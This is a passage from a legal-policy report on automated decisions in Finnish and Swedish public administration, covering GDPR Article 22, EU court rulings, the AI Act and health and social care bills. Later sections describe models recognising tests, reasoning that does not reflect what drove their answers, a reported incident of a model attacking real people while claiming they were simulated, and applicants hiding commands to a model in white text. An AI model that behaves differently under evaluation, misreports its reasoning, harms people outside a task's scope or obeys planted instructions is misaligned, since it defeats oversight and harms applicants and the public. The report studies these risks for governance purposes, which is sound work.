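Finnish authorities may use trained models to assist people, as Humppila did, but not to settle cases alone. The authorities therefore use these models in areas that the 2023 reform did not regulate, where the main limits come from EU law.

### What the Finnish chapter leaves out

The Finnish chapter on automated decisions applies only when software settles a case. According to *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi terveydenhuoltolain 51 §:n muuttamisesta* (Hallitus, 2026), a Finnish government draft bill on health care, the chapter normally covers neither the treatment of patients nor AI that only helps an official prepare a case.

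The rules don't cover risk scoring either. If a model picks out a tax return for closer examination, an official or rule-based software still decides the case later.

### Adding a click

In the invented benefit from earlier, an official judges whether an applicant's travel to hospital is a "special reason" to disregard part of her income. Suppose the authority buys a large language model that can read such pleas and write decisions. There are three ways to use it:

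- **No official.** The software sends out the model's decision. Section 53 e forbids this, because nobody has assessed the plea and the outcome does not follow written rules.
- **A real review.** The model drafts a refusal, and an official reads the plea, corrects the draft if necessary and signs it. This is lawful, and the chapter does not apply. PRH describes its own drafting software in these terms.
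- **A click.** The official approves the draft without reading the plea. Under the Government's interpretation, the decision is still automated, so it is as unlawful as sending it out with no official at all.

The case file can look the same whether an official really reviewed a draft or just clicked to approve it, since it contains a draft, a name and a time in both cases. Workload is better evidence of how carefully officials review drafts. An official who handles 40 drafts in a 7.5-hour day has about 11 minutes for each, while one who handles 300 has 90 seconds. The chapter sets no minimum time for a review, and an authority that considers its system decision support has no duty under the chapter to check how carefully its officials read.

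The authority's special duties also change:

| | Rule-based software decides alone | Trained model drafts, official reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Someone approves the lawfulness of written rules | required | not required |
| Testing and monitoring under chapter 6 a | required | not required |
| Published deployment decision | required | not required |
| Notice to the person that software was used | required | not required |
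| Who answers for the result | people named for each task | the official who signs |

A trained model that drafts decisions for an official to sign is less predictable than rule-based automation, yet it comes with fewer special duties. Finnish law relies on the official, who is personally liable for the decision just as if no software had been involved. That is reasonable if officials review the drafts, but the Swedish audit of 2020 found that caseworkers sometimes skipped checks the system had assigned to them. An authority that bought the model to save time also has little reason to slow its staff down.

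Systems that combine a trained model with rule-based software are harder to classify. Suppose a trained model reads the income figure from a photographed payslip, and rule-based software then calculates the benefit and issues the decision. The calculation follows written rules, but the figure that determines the result comes from the model. The Administration Committee accepted AI as an aid to the person preparing a case, but in this example no person prepares the case. I expect a cautious lawyer would require an official to confirm the figure, though the Act does not mention this situation.

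Section 28 in Sweden does not exclude trained models, so an official's click to approve a decision matters mainly under Article 22 of the GDPR. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) compares Finland with Germany, where software, including software that learns from data, may decide cases that leave no room for discretion.

### Choosing whom to investigate

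Swedish lawyers usually treat the choice of whom to investigate as a step in handling a case, not as a decision. Someone selected for a benefit check therefore gets no reasons for the selection and cannot appeal it. They can only challenge the decision that follows. If the check finds no problem, there may be nothing to challenge, even if the payment arrived weeks late.

The general duties of objectivity and equal treatment still apply to the selection, but people who do not know why an agency chose them can hardly rely on those duties.

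Courts can apply human rights law to selection systems without settling whether those systems make decisions. In February 2020, as Mäntylä and colleagues note, the District Court of The Hague found that SyRI, a Dutch government tool for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention also binds Finland and Sweden.

### The SCHUFA ruling

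In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a broader view of what counts as a decision (case C-634/21). The German company SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

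The Court held that SCHUFA made an automated decision under Article 22(1) by calculating the score, if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise the law would have left a gap, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which claimed it made no decision, would not have had to explain it.

Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, now the Deputy-Ombudsman investigating Humppila, wrote in 2024 that the Court's concept of a decision was clearly broader than the one in Finnish administrative law. According to Hallitus, she suggested "act" or "action" as a more accurate Finnish word for it.

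The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, and it may not apply when the model and the official belong to the same authority. The reasoning fits that situation fairly well, because an official who nearly always follows a model gives the person affected no more protection than a bank that follows a score. But an authority would normally have the information needed to explain its own model, so the gap in protection that worried the Court would be smaller.

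It is also difficult to show that officials draw strongly on a model. Suppose they approve 990 of 1,000 drafts unchanged. They may have corrected the only ten drafts that were wrong, or 40 may have been wrong and they missed 30. The approval rate is 99 per cent either way, so someone has to check a sample independently to find out which happened.

A risk score can affect both who is investigated and what the investigator decides. Försäkringskassan used a model to select people for investigation, and an investigator then decided about the benefit. The selection could fall under Article 22 if being investigated affects a person significantly enough, for instance by delaying money they need for rent. The benefit decision could fall under it if investigators relied heavily on the score. No court has ruled on either question, and the agency withdrew the model before the data protection authority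 reached them.

If Article 22 applies to a score, a Finnish authority cannot rely on section 53 e for permission, because that section authorises only decisions that settle a case. The authority would need another statute with its own safeguards, or the person's explicit consent.

### What the authority must explain

Case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for the logic behind the assessment. The Court required an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and addressed two common excuses for not giving one.

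According to Hallitus' summary, complicated processing does not release an organisation from its duty to explain. An authority that uses a trained model for decisions covered by Article 22 therefore cannot avoid this duty by saying that nobody understands the model.

The other is trade secrecy. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that excludes trade secrets. The person is better off than the union economist who asked how Trelleborg's welfare software worked, because someone independent at least sees the material.

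However, the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions under Article 22. If an official genuinely reviews a model's draft, the GDPR may give the person no right to learn how the model worked. National law still requires the official to give reasons for the decision, but these need not mention the model.

### Two definitions that almost fit together

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system by its technique, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Finnish chapter allows only rules that a natural person has drawn up. At first sight, then, the AI Act does not cover any software that may decide a Finnish case alone.

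The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system, published in February 2025, show that the fit is not exact. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

| System | May it decide a Finnish case alone? | Is it AI under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| A program that applies the benefit formula | yes | no |
| A rule that uses the average of the last three months' income, as a statute prescribes | yes | no |
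| An expert system that draws conclusions from knowledge written down by specialists | possibly | probably |
| A logistic regression trained on old cases | no | doubtful |
| A neural network or large language model | no | yes |

An expert system can fall under both the Finnish chapter and the AI Act. Its knowledge comes from people, but the guidelines classify systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI, with early medical diagnosis systems as an example. An authority that used an expert system to decide benefit cases might therefore have to comply with both.

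Logistic regression is a statistical method that gives each factor a weight and turns the total into a probability. If the weights come from old cases, it is a trained model, and Finnish law does not allow its use to make automated decisions. The guidelines count machine learning as AI, but a passage on optimisation excludes linear and logistic regression on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It is unclear how far that exclusion extends. An agency that scores benefit claimants by logistic regression could argue that it does not use AI, and in Finland it could add that it does not make automated decisions. If both arguments succeeded, the main remaining limits on the scoring would be the GDPR and the general rules on discrimination and good administration.

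The AI Act's exclusion of systems based on written rules matters most in Sweden. None of the agencies in the 2020 audit used AI for their automated decisions. If that is still true, the AI Act adds no safeguards to those decisions, and Sweden has no detailed national rules for them either.

### Duties for systems that decide on public benefits

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Four of the resulting duties matter most here:

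- Human oversight: the authority must assign competent people, with training and authority, to supervise the system. Its design must let them understand its limits, override its output and guard against trusting it too readily.
- Impact assessment: before first use, the authority must describe how it will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do and what will happen if the harm occurs. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that this assessment must cover discrimination.
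- Registration: a public authority must register its use of the system in an EU database.
- Explanation: someone adversely affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The authority must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. All of this applies even when the decision is not fully automated. The language model that drafts benefit refusals would normally be high-risk even if an official carefully reviewed every draft. Requiring an official to click to approve each decision takes a system out of the Finnish chapter but not out of the AI Act.

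However, a system may fall outside the Act's high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. A tool that sorts incoming letters by language would qualify for this exception, but one that assesses an applicant's circumstances almost certainly would not. It is less clear whether software that selects benefit claimants for investigation is high-risk, since an agency could argue that the software looks for suspicious claims and does not evaluate eligibility. A model that selects tax returns for examination is probably not high-risk, because tax is not on the list of essential benefits.

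These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes public benefits, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Sweden has started to prepare its supervision. *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (Regeringskansliet, 2026) names the telecoms regulator PTS, the data protection authority and the financial supervisor, among others, as competent authorities.

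### Finland's bill on technology in social care

In 2026, Finland worked on two bills about technology in public services. Both concern service delivery, so the 2023 chapter does not cover them.

The social care bill would let providers support clients, most of all older people, with technology ranging from stove guards and automatic lighting to sensor mats, care cameras and remote visits. The government wanted the law in force by January 2026. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 51/2025 vp* (2025), the Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) noted that providers apparently already used much of this technology, and said that parliament had to regulate without delay any use that affected basic rights. It did not object to the technology itself, but thought the bill did not distinguish enough between devices such as stove guards and bedroom cameras.

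Parliament's Social Affairs and Health Committee rewrote the bill, and the Constitutional Law Committee rejected the new wording on 26 May 2026. According to Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 36/2026 vp* (2026), the draft divided the technology into three situations that partly overlapped and had identical conditions, so the division had no real effect. The Constitutional Law Committee also found it unclear whether the general provision on supportive technology allowed intrusions into privacy, and it made clearer rules on both points a condition for passing the bill as an ordinary law.

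The committee also suggested that the conditions could differ according to whether the client understands the technology and can consent to it. For clients who cannot, the law should specify when a provider may monitor movement, sound, location or vital functions. Under its suggestions, a provider might open a video link at an agreed time, or when there is a particular reason to suspect immediate danger and the client probably cannot call for help. The client must be able to notice the connection, for example through a sound or a light.

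In July, Valtioneuvosto's *Hallitus täydentää esitystä teknologian hyödyntämisestä sosiaalihuollon palveluissa* (2026) announced a government supplement to the bill. Demokraatti's *Uusi esitys kritisoidusta ”teknohoivasta* (2026) reports that the supplement's conditions become stricter the more a device intrudes on basic rights, and that they take the client's understanding into account. In *Muistiliiton lausunto* (2026), Muistiliitto, the Finnish Alzheimer Society, found that the supplement answered the committee's main points. In *Lakiesitystä teknologian käytöstä sosiaalihuollossa on vielä täsmennettävä* (2026), the disability association Invalidiliitto still saw significant gaps in privacy and equality.

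In mid-November, Social Democratic members of the Social Affairs and Health Committee complained that the government side had again blocked a constitutional review. In a press release that appears in Cedar News' *Sosiaali- ja terveysvaliokunnan sd-edustajat* (2026), they accused the government of putting a 51-million-euro cut in regional funding ahead of older people's rights. The opposition has an interest in presenting the dispute that way, but the cut shows that the government counts on the technology to save money. The bill does not appear to have passed by then.

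### Finland's bill on the need for health care

The other bill would let software assess whether someone needs primary health care and how urgently. At present, section 51 of the Finnish Health Care Act reserves this assessment for health professionals. Under the May 2026 draft, the regional authorities that run health care could use automation, including AI, on several conditions:

- the patient has given explicit consent and can always have a professional make the assessment instead;
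- the software suits Finnish health care and follows medically acceptable criteria;
- the authority checks the quality before use, monitors the system and manages the risks to safety, legal protection and equality;
- it names a person responsible for these duties and publishes an intelligible description of how the automation works.

Partly because of the SCHUFA ruling, the ministry behind the draft concluded, with some hesitation, that the assessment would be an automated decision under Article 22. The draft takes the named roles and the published description from the 2023 reform but leaves out the requirement that a person write the rules.

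It also faces a constitutional difficulty. In 2019, the Constitutional Law Committee considered automation unsuitable for decisions that require wide discretion, and the government (Hallitus) admits that assessing the need for care requires such discretion. The government replies that the assessment is not a decision on treatment and that using the software is voluntary. The first reply is weak because, according to the same draft, the assessment affects whether and how soon a patient gets care. The second is stronger, but it depends on how easily patients can reach a professional. If the software answers at once and the telephone queue takes hours, many patients will not feel they have much choice.

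The ministry surveyed 46 regional health care staff in 2025, and 33 said patients should be able to get the assessment through a digital service without direct contact with a professional, while 12 said they should not. The ministry acknowledged that some of the 33 may still have wanted a professional to check the result.

In response to the draft, a public health care provider argued in *Lausunto* (2026) that AI could recognise individual situations better than earlier rule-based models, which were often rigid. The Finnish Medical Association, Lääkäriliitto (2026), opposed the bill because it left questions of liability open and could delay care. It added that patients would have to decide, with incomplete information, whether to ask for a professional. Amnesty (2026) objected that the assessment controls access to care and should rest primarily on individual professional judgement.

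The Council of Regulatory Impact Analysis, which reviews the impact assessments of government bills, gave its opinion in July. Demokraatti's *Lakineuvostolta kritiikkiä hoitotarpeen arvioinnin automatisoinnille* (2026) reported that the council found no figures for the savings or for the costs of investment, maintenance and supervision. The council wanted a closer analysis of how errors would affect patients' safety and legal protection, including whether automation could delay urgent care. It also asked whether AI might reduce human error.

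Both questions need numbers. In an invented example, 100,000 people use the service in a year and 2 per cent need urgent care. If the software recognises 95 per cent of the urgent cases, it misses 100 people (2,000 × 0.05). If nurses recognise 93 per cent, they miss 140, and the software is safer. If nurses recognise 98 per cent, they miss 40, and the software puts 60 more people at risk.

The Council rated the draft's impact assessment as satisfactory but recommended corrections before the government submitted the bill to parliament. By then the draft also amended the act on health and social care data, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Hoidon tarpeen arvioinnin automaatiota koskevan lakiesityksen vaikutusarvioita täydennettävä* (2026). The Constitutional Law Committee had not yet examined the draft, although the government considered this desirable.

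## Which mechanisms still work when the system does not follow written rules

Other Finnish laws could follow the health care draft and drop the requirement that a person write the rules, so it matters which remaining safeguards would still protect people.

The invented benefit is a hard test for these mechanisms. Suppose an applicant argues that her travel to hospital is a "special reason" to disregard part of her income. A large language model, whose instructions contain the statute, the authority's guidance and some earlier decisions, accepts or rejects her argument and writes the reasons. Ordinary software then calculates the amount, and no official sees the case. Finland forbids this arrangement, and a Swedish authority would have to judge from its general duties whether it could defend using it.

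### The limit on permitted decisions

Section 53 e of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act assumes that an authority can tell in advance which cases need individual judgement. Rule-based software makes this practical, because a plea that matches no rule goes to an official. A language model, however, will answer any plea, including unforeseen ones. A legislature that wanted the model to decide unforeseen pleas would have to replace the limit in section 53 e with a different one.

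Other countries draw the line differently. Germany excludes discretionary cases, which would also rule out the plea. Mäntylä and colleagues report that in 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled out independent AI systems without human control and required whoever is responsible to be able to explain the process to the person concerned. They also cite a 2025 article by the legal scholar Covilla, who sees a tendency in Europe not to prohibit AI in discretionary decisions.

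One possible replacement is to let the model accept pleas but never reject them. Suppose 10,000 people plead special reasons in a year and 6,000 of them are right. The model accepts 95 per cent of the justified pleas (5,700) and mistakenly accepts 5 per cent of the others (200). Officials then read the remaining 4,100 instead of all 10,000, and the authority pays for the 200 mistaken grants. Only 300 of the 4,100 pleas are justified, so officials would also learn that most of the pleas they read are bad, and they might start to presume that each one is.

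Another mechanism is to have the model pass any plea it is unsure about to a human. This works only if the model tends to express doubt when it is wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 simple questions. When Anthropic's models got a question wrong, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. An authority that relied on expressed doubt would therefore miss most of the errors, and how many it missed would depend on which company supplied the model. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right.

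### Proof from documents

Because the written rules determine the results, a Finnish authority can use its documents to prove that its procedure is lawful. For example, a lawyer who reads that the software compares current income with a threshold knows what will happen to every applicant.

The authority could document the model just as thoroughly by recording its instructions, name, version and settings, and a lawyer could confirm that the instructions describe the law correctly. But this would not show how the model would treat a particular plea. For example, the instruction "accept documented costs of necessary medical treatment" leaves it to the model whether acupuncture counts as treatment and a bus ticket as documentation. Guidance to officials also leaves such questions open, but the law does not treat that guidance as proof that their decisions are lawful.

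The authority would have to rely on test results instead of documents. It could ask several officials to decide old pleas independently and compare the model's answers with theirs. This takes much more work than testing a formula, and the officials may disagree about the right answer. An error rate that is low overall may also be high for people who write poorly or in a second language. As with the Swedish learner's permits, the authority would need about 300 test cases without an error to be reasonably sure that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. It would need that many for each group it checked, so ten groups would require about 3,000 pleas with agreed answers.

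### Like cases and unlike answers

Equal treatment requires more than a low error rate. Two applicants who make the same hospital trip should get the same answer, even if one calls it "dialysis transport" and the other "getting to the kidney clinic".

Kelly and colleagues tested how consistently AI models answer variants of the same question. They wrote 136 families of four questions, each with one original and three variants that changed names, order or layout but tested the same ability at the same difficulty. They put each question to each model six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

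These figures overstate the problem for a benefits authority in some respects. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on the strict measure. But each question has one right answer, which many pleas do not. This makes the questions easier than legal judgement, so high scores do not show that a model would judge pleas well.

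The pattern of errors matters more here than their number. In most of the four-question families where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, it failed on one question and answered the other three correctly every time. By contrast, if rule-based software handles an income of 1,000 euros correctly, it will also handle 1,050 correctly, provided the rules have no threshold between the two. A model that handles "dialysis transport" correctly may still fail on "getting to the kidney clinic", so each test of a model is weaker evidence about similar cases than a test of rule-based software.

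In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. This kind of error is worrying in software that is supposed to notice special reasons.

An authority could easily remove some of the inconsistency by running the model five times and taking the majority answer. If the model accepts a certain plea nine times out of ten, the majority of five runs will accept it about 99 times out of 100. About half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, where voting can help. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and voting would not correct those because the majority answer would also be wrong.

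### When a model recognises a test

Testing before launch relies on the system behaving the same way afterwards. Software can be written to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's engine software did when it recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly. But engineers had to write that function, and other people could find it in the code.

A trained model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*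 (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters little unless it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such an effect by examining the model's internal workings during its own audits. A judging model linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

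These studies mostly concern software agents that carry out long tasks. A benefit application gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and an authority could reduce them further by testing on real past applications in exactly the same format as new ones. The authority should still rely less on tests before launch than it would for a formula, and more on checking live decisions, where the 2020 audit found Swedish agencies weakest.

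### Reasons that match the cause

Rule-based software produces the reasons and the decision from the same calculation, so if an applicant finds a wrong income figure in the letter, the decision was based on that figure too.

A language model produces its reasons by the same process as any other text. Training rewards answers that are correct and that people find convincing, but it does not directly reward an accurate account of what inside the model led to the answer. Researchers have shown in several ways that the reasons a model gives can differ from what led to its answer.

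*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the written reasoning reached the answer in some other way.

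In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked inside a smaller model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

Those models are now old, but more recent work suggests that the problem remains. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to replay a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside a cybersecurity test. The model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.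 Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. An authority would therefore learn little by asking its model whether a foreign name counts against an applicant.

A model's final answer does not always follow from the steps it writes down either. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models made mistakes on simple text procedures. In 42 of them, the response reached the correct result and then gave a different one. Most of these mistakes came from the smallest models.

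Officials also rationalise. Someone who rejects a plea because its tone annoyed him may write that the costs were not documented. Administrative courts have always faced this problem, and they check whether the stated reasons support the decision, not what motivated the official. By that standard, a model's letter is good enough if its reasons hold up legally. This argument is strong for a single letter but weaker for 10,000 letters from the same model, because a hidden influence in the model affects all of them and can't be detected from any one letter.

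One advantage of a model over an official is that an authority can rerun it on the same plea with one detail changed, whereas an official would remember the file. Suppose the authority reruns 2,000 old pleas unchanged, and 40 results differ by chance. It then reruns them with only the applicants' names replaced, and 100 differ. The names probably account for the additional 60, or 3 per cent of the pleas. This method finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test.

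A more thorough solution is to give the model a smaller task. It could answer set questions about the plea, such as whether the applicant is receiving medical treatment, how much she spends on travel each month and which receipts she has attached. A written rule would then determine whether those facts amount to a special reason. The letter would state the facts and the rule, and the applicant could challenge either. Pleas that fit none of the questions would go to an official. This would restore most of what the written rules offered, but the model would no longer decide the hard cases.

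### Reconstructing a single case

The Finnish duty to keep case records works well when decisions follow a formula, because anyone with the old version of the rules and the recorded income can reproduce the decision exactly.

To reproduce a model's decision, an authority would need the same model version, instructions and settings, the full text of the plea, and a record of any random choices the software made. It can store all of these except the model, unless it runs its own copy. Suppliers replace models quickly. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models in autumn 2026, and 16 of them had come out after the researchers finished writing their questions in late July. They had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select the questions but could not test it, because Google had retired it and was sending requests to its successor. If a court asked in 2029 how a model had decided a plea in 2026, the authority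 might have only the stored text to show.

Even an exact rerun would show only that the model gives the same answer again, not why. Not knowing why matters most when the authority wants to find other people affected by the same error. If a written rule is faulty, the records identify everyone to whom it applied, but if the model misinterpreted a plea about dialysis, there is no defined group to search for. The authority could run all the old pleas through a corrected version and have officials read those where the answer changes. This is feasible but could mean reading hundreds of files for each error found.

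### What outlasts the written rules

The remaining mechanisms work even if no one can read the rules, so they can apply to a language model unchanged. But frequent model updates, outside suppliers and a large volume of cases weaken them.

| Mechanism | What it presupposes | Effect of frequent updates | Effect of an outside supplier | Effect of a large volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment decision | a system that stays as described | goes out of date with each version | the authority may learn of a change late | little |
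| Named responsible people | tasks that a careful person can carry out | approvals have to start again | those who know the model best work elsewhere | one lapse affects thousands |
| Error log | a way to recognise an error | old entries may not apply to the new version | repairs depend on the supplier | most errors stay hidden without sampling |
| Notice | knowledge that software decided | none | none | none |
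| Human review | an official with time to read the plea | none, if the reviewer reads the plea afresh | none, if the reviewer reads the plea afresh | hurried reviews |
| Publication | documents that outsiders can understand | test results may describe a retired version | trade secrets | statistics become more informative |
| Ombudsman inquiry | an authority that can explain its system | the ruling may come after the model has gone | the supplier may not have to answer | complaints reveal only a fraction |

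The deployment decision is easy to adapt. A new version of a language model would nearly always require a new decision under the Finnish Act, because any answer may come out differently. An authority could require by contract that the supplier keep one version running and change it only after new tests and a new decision. If this happened every few months, the decisions might become a formality.

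A system's settings matter as well as its version. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of computation Google's Gemini 4 Carbon uses for an answer from high to low, its score for consistent answers on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent. A manager who chose the low setting to save money would change the decisions without changing the instructions.

The duties of the named roles would have to change. The lawyer who approves the rules could still approve the instructions, but someone would also have to approve the test results and decide what error rate is acceptable. The Finnish Act has no such role. It would be an uncomfortable one, because whoever signed a document accepting 2 per cent wrong refusals would do so knowingly, although officials working without software may make as many mistakes that nobody has counted. A legislature that wanted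 such systems would have to set the lawful error rate, or at least say who may set it.

The error log works only if someone can recognise an error and then repair it. If a rule uses the wrong month's income, a programmer corrects one line and every other result stays the same. But if an authority adds "accept dialysis transport" to a model's instructions, the model may also become more likely to accept gym memberships, so the authority has to run a complete new round of tests after every repair.

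A notice that software made the decision is no harder to give for a model than for a formula, and the recipient has more reason to want it. Human review is also more useful, since an official can read the plea afresh without knowing why the model rejected it. The danger is that reviews could take up much of the time the model saves. If officials spend ten minutes on each of the 10,000 pleas, they need about 1,670 hours a year. Suppose the model decides them all and refuses 4,000. If 5 per cent of those applicants request rectification and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 100 hours. If 40 per cent do, the reviews take 800 hours, nearly half of the original work. Language models make such requests much easier to write. According to Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they have already drastically increased the workload of many courts,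 tribunals and complaints bodies.

If an authority publishes the instructions it gives a model, applicants can word their requests to suit them. Some may even hide a command to the model in an attachment, for example in white letters on a white page, which would not work on software that only compares numbers. Publishing a benefit formula carries less risk, because applicants can use it to check their benefit but gain nothing else from it unless they lie about their income. Test results would be safer to publish than instructions, and probably more useful to a journalist.

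An ombudsman could examine a language model with the same powers as a rule-based system, and Maija Sakslin's demand for readily explainable systems would put the burden of explanation on the authority. It is harder to get information from the supplier, because the authority can pass on only what its contract entitles it to know. The length of inquiries is also a problem, since a language model could easily be several versions newer by the end of an inquiry as long as the one into Kela.

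### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Many proposals for using AI in public decisions rely on an official to check the result. Few experiments have tested such checks with officials and real files, so the evidence comes mainly from similar situations.

In an experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. People did tend to add something where they were already better than the AI.

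Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found no sign that people follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Officials who defer to a system may therefore be showing the ordinary habit of accepting advice more than a special faith in computers. The same habit affects officials who sign what a colleague has drafted.

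How an authority organises work can strengthen that habit. In 2020, Sweden's employment service introduced a machine-learning system that helps to decide which jobseekers need more personal support. Officials still formally make the decision, but they must give separate reasons only if they depart from the system's recommendation, according to *Raportti* (Finér 2026), an announcement by the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, a Finnish think tank close to the Social Democrats. An official with a long queue therefore has a reason to agree, but remains responsible if the recommendation was wrong.

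An authority could reverse this by asking for reasons in both cases, or by having officials record their own view of some cases before they see the model's. It could also add drafts with known errors to the queue, without telling the officials, and count how many they catch. If the officials approve most of these drafts, the authority should stop describing the process as human review.

### Letting AI draft the rules

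A language model could draft processing rules from the statute, the guidance and thousands of old decisions, rather than decide cases itself or leave a lawyer to write every rule by hand. A person would check, correct and adopt the rules, and ordinary software would apply them. For the invented benefit, the model might propose a rule accepting documented travel costs for dialysis up to 250 euros a month.

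Read strictly, the Finnish definition of processing rules excludes rules written by a model, even if a person signed them, because a person must draw up the rules. But when software drafts a decision and an official reviews and signs it, authorities treat the decision as the official's. The purposes behind the definition also point towards allowing model-written rules that a person has signed. The rules would exist before any case arises, a lawyer could compare them with the statute, and a named person would answer for them.

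Whether a person who reviews a draft has drawn up the final rules probably depends on how carefully they review it. A lawyer who works through the draft, looks up the provisions and corrects the errors has a good claim to have drawn them up. Approving 200 rules in an afternoon is more like approving decisions without reading them. No Finnish court has ruled on the question, and a legislature that favoured this route would do well to settle it by adding the word "adopted" to the definition and requiring the check to be documented.

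The EU AI Act's exclusion for rules "defined solely by natural persons" may not cover rules that a model drafted. The software that applies those rules would probably still fall outside the Act, because it infers nothing itself, but a cautious authority might not want to rely on that.

In practice, a lawyer can check rules much more easily than decisions, because a rule stays the same while the lawyer reads it and needs checking once rather than 10,000 times. Models also do best on this type of task. On mathematical and rule-following questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, its highest score in any category.

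Omissions and combinations of rules are hard to review. A lawyer who reads an otherwise good list of accepted travel costs may not notice that it leaves out people who accompany a sick child. Rules that are each lawful may also produce an unlawful result together. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and 20 allow over a million. No lawyer can read a million outcomes, but a computer can check them all and report any that break a principle the lawyer has stated, such as that higher travel costs should never reduce a benefit.

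Old decisions are a risky source for the rules. If officials have treated one group more strictly for years, the model may turn that habit into a neatly worded condition. The condition would at least be visible, unlike a habit learned inside a trained model, so a lawyer could check whether it has a basis in the statute and delete it if it doesn't.

An authority can also estimate how many errors a check misses. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in the draft before a lawyer checks it, and the lawyer finds 14 of them (70 per cent) along with 21 real errors. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the draft had around 30 real errors (21 ÷ 0.7). About nine are still there, so the authority knows it should check again. Finnish law does not require such a test, whether AI or people draft the rules.

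### The case for wider use

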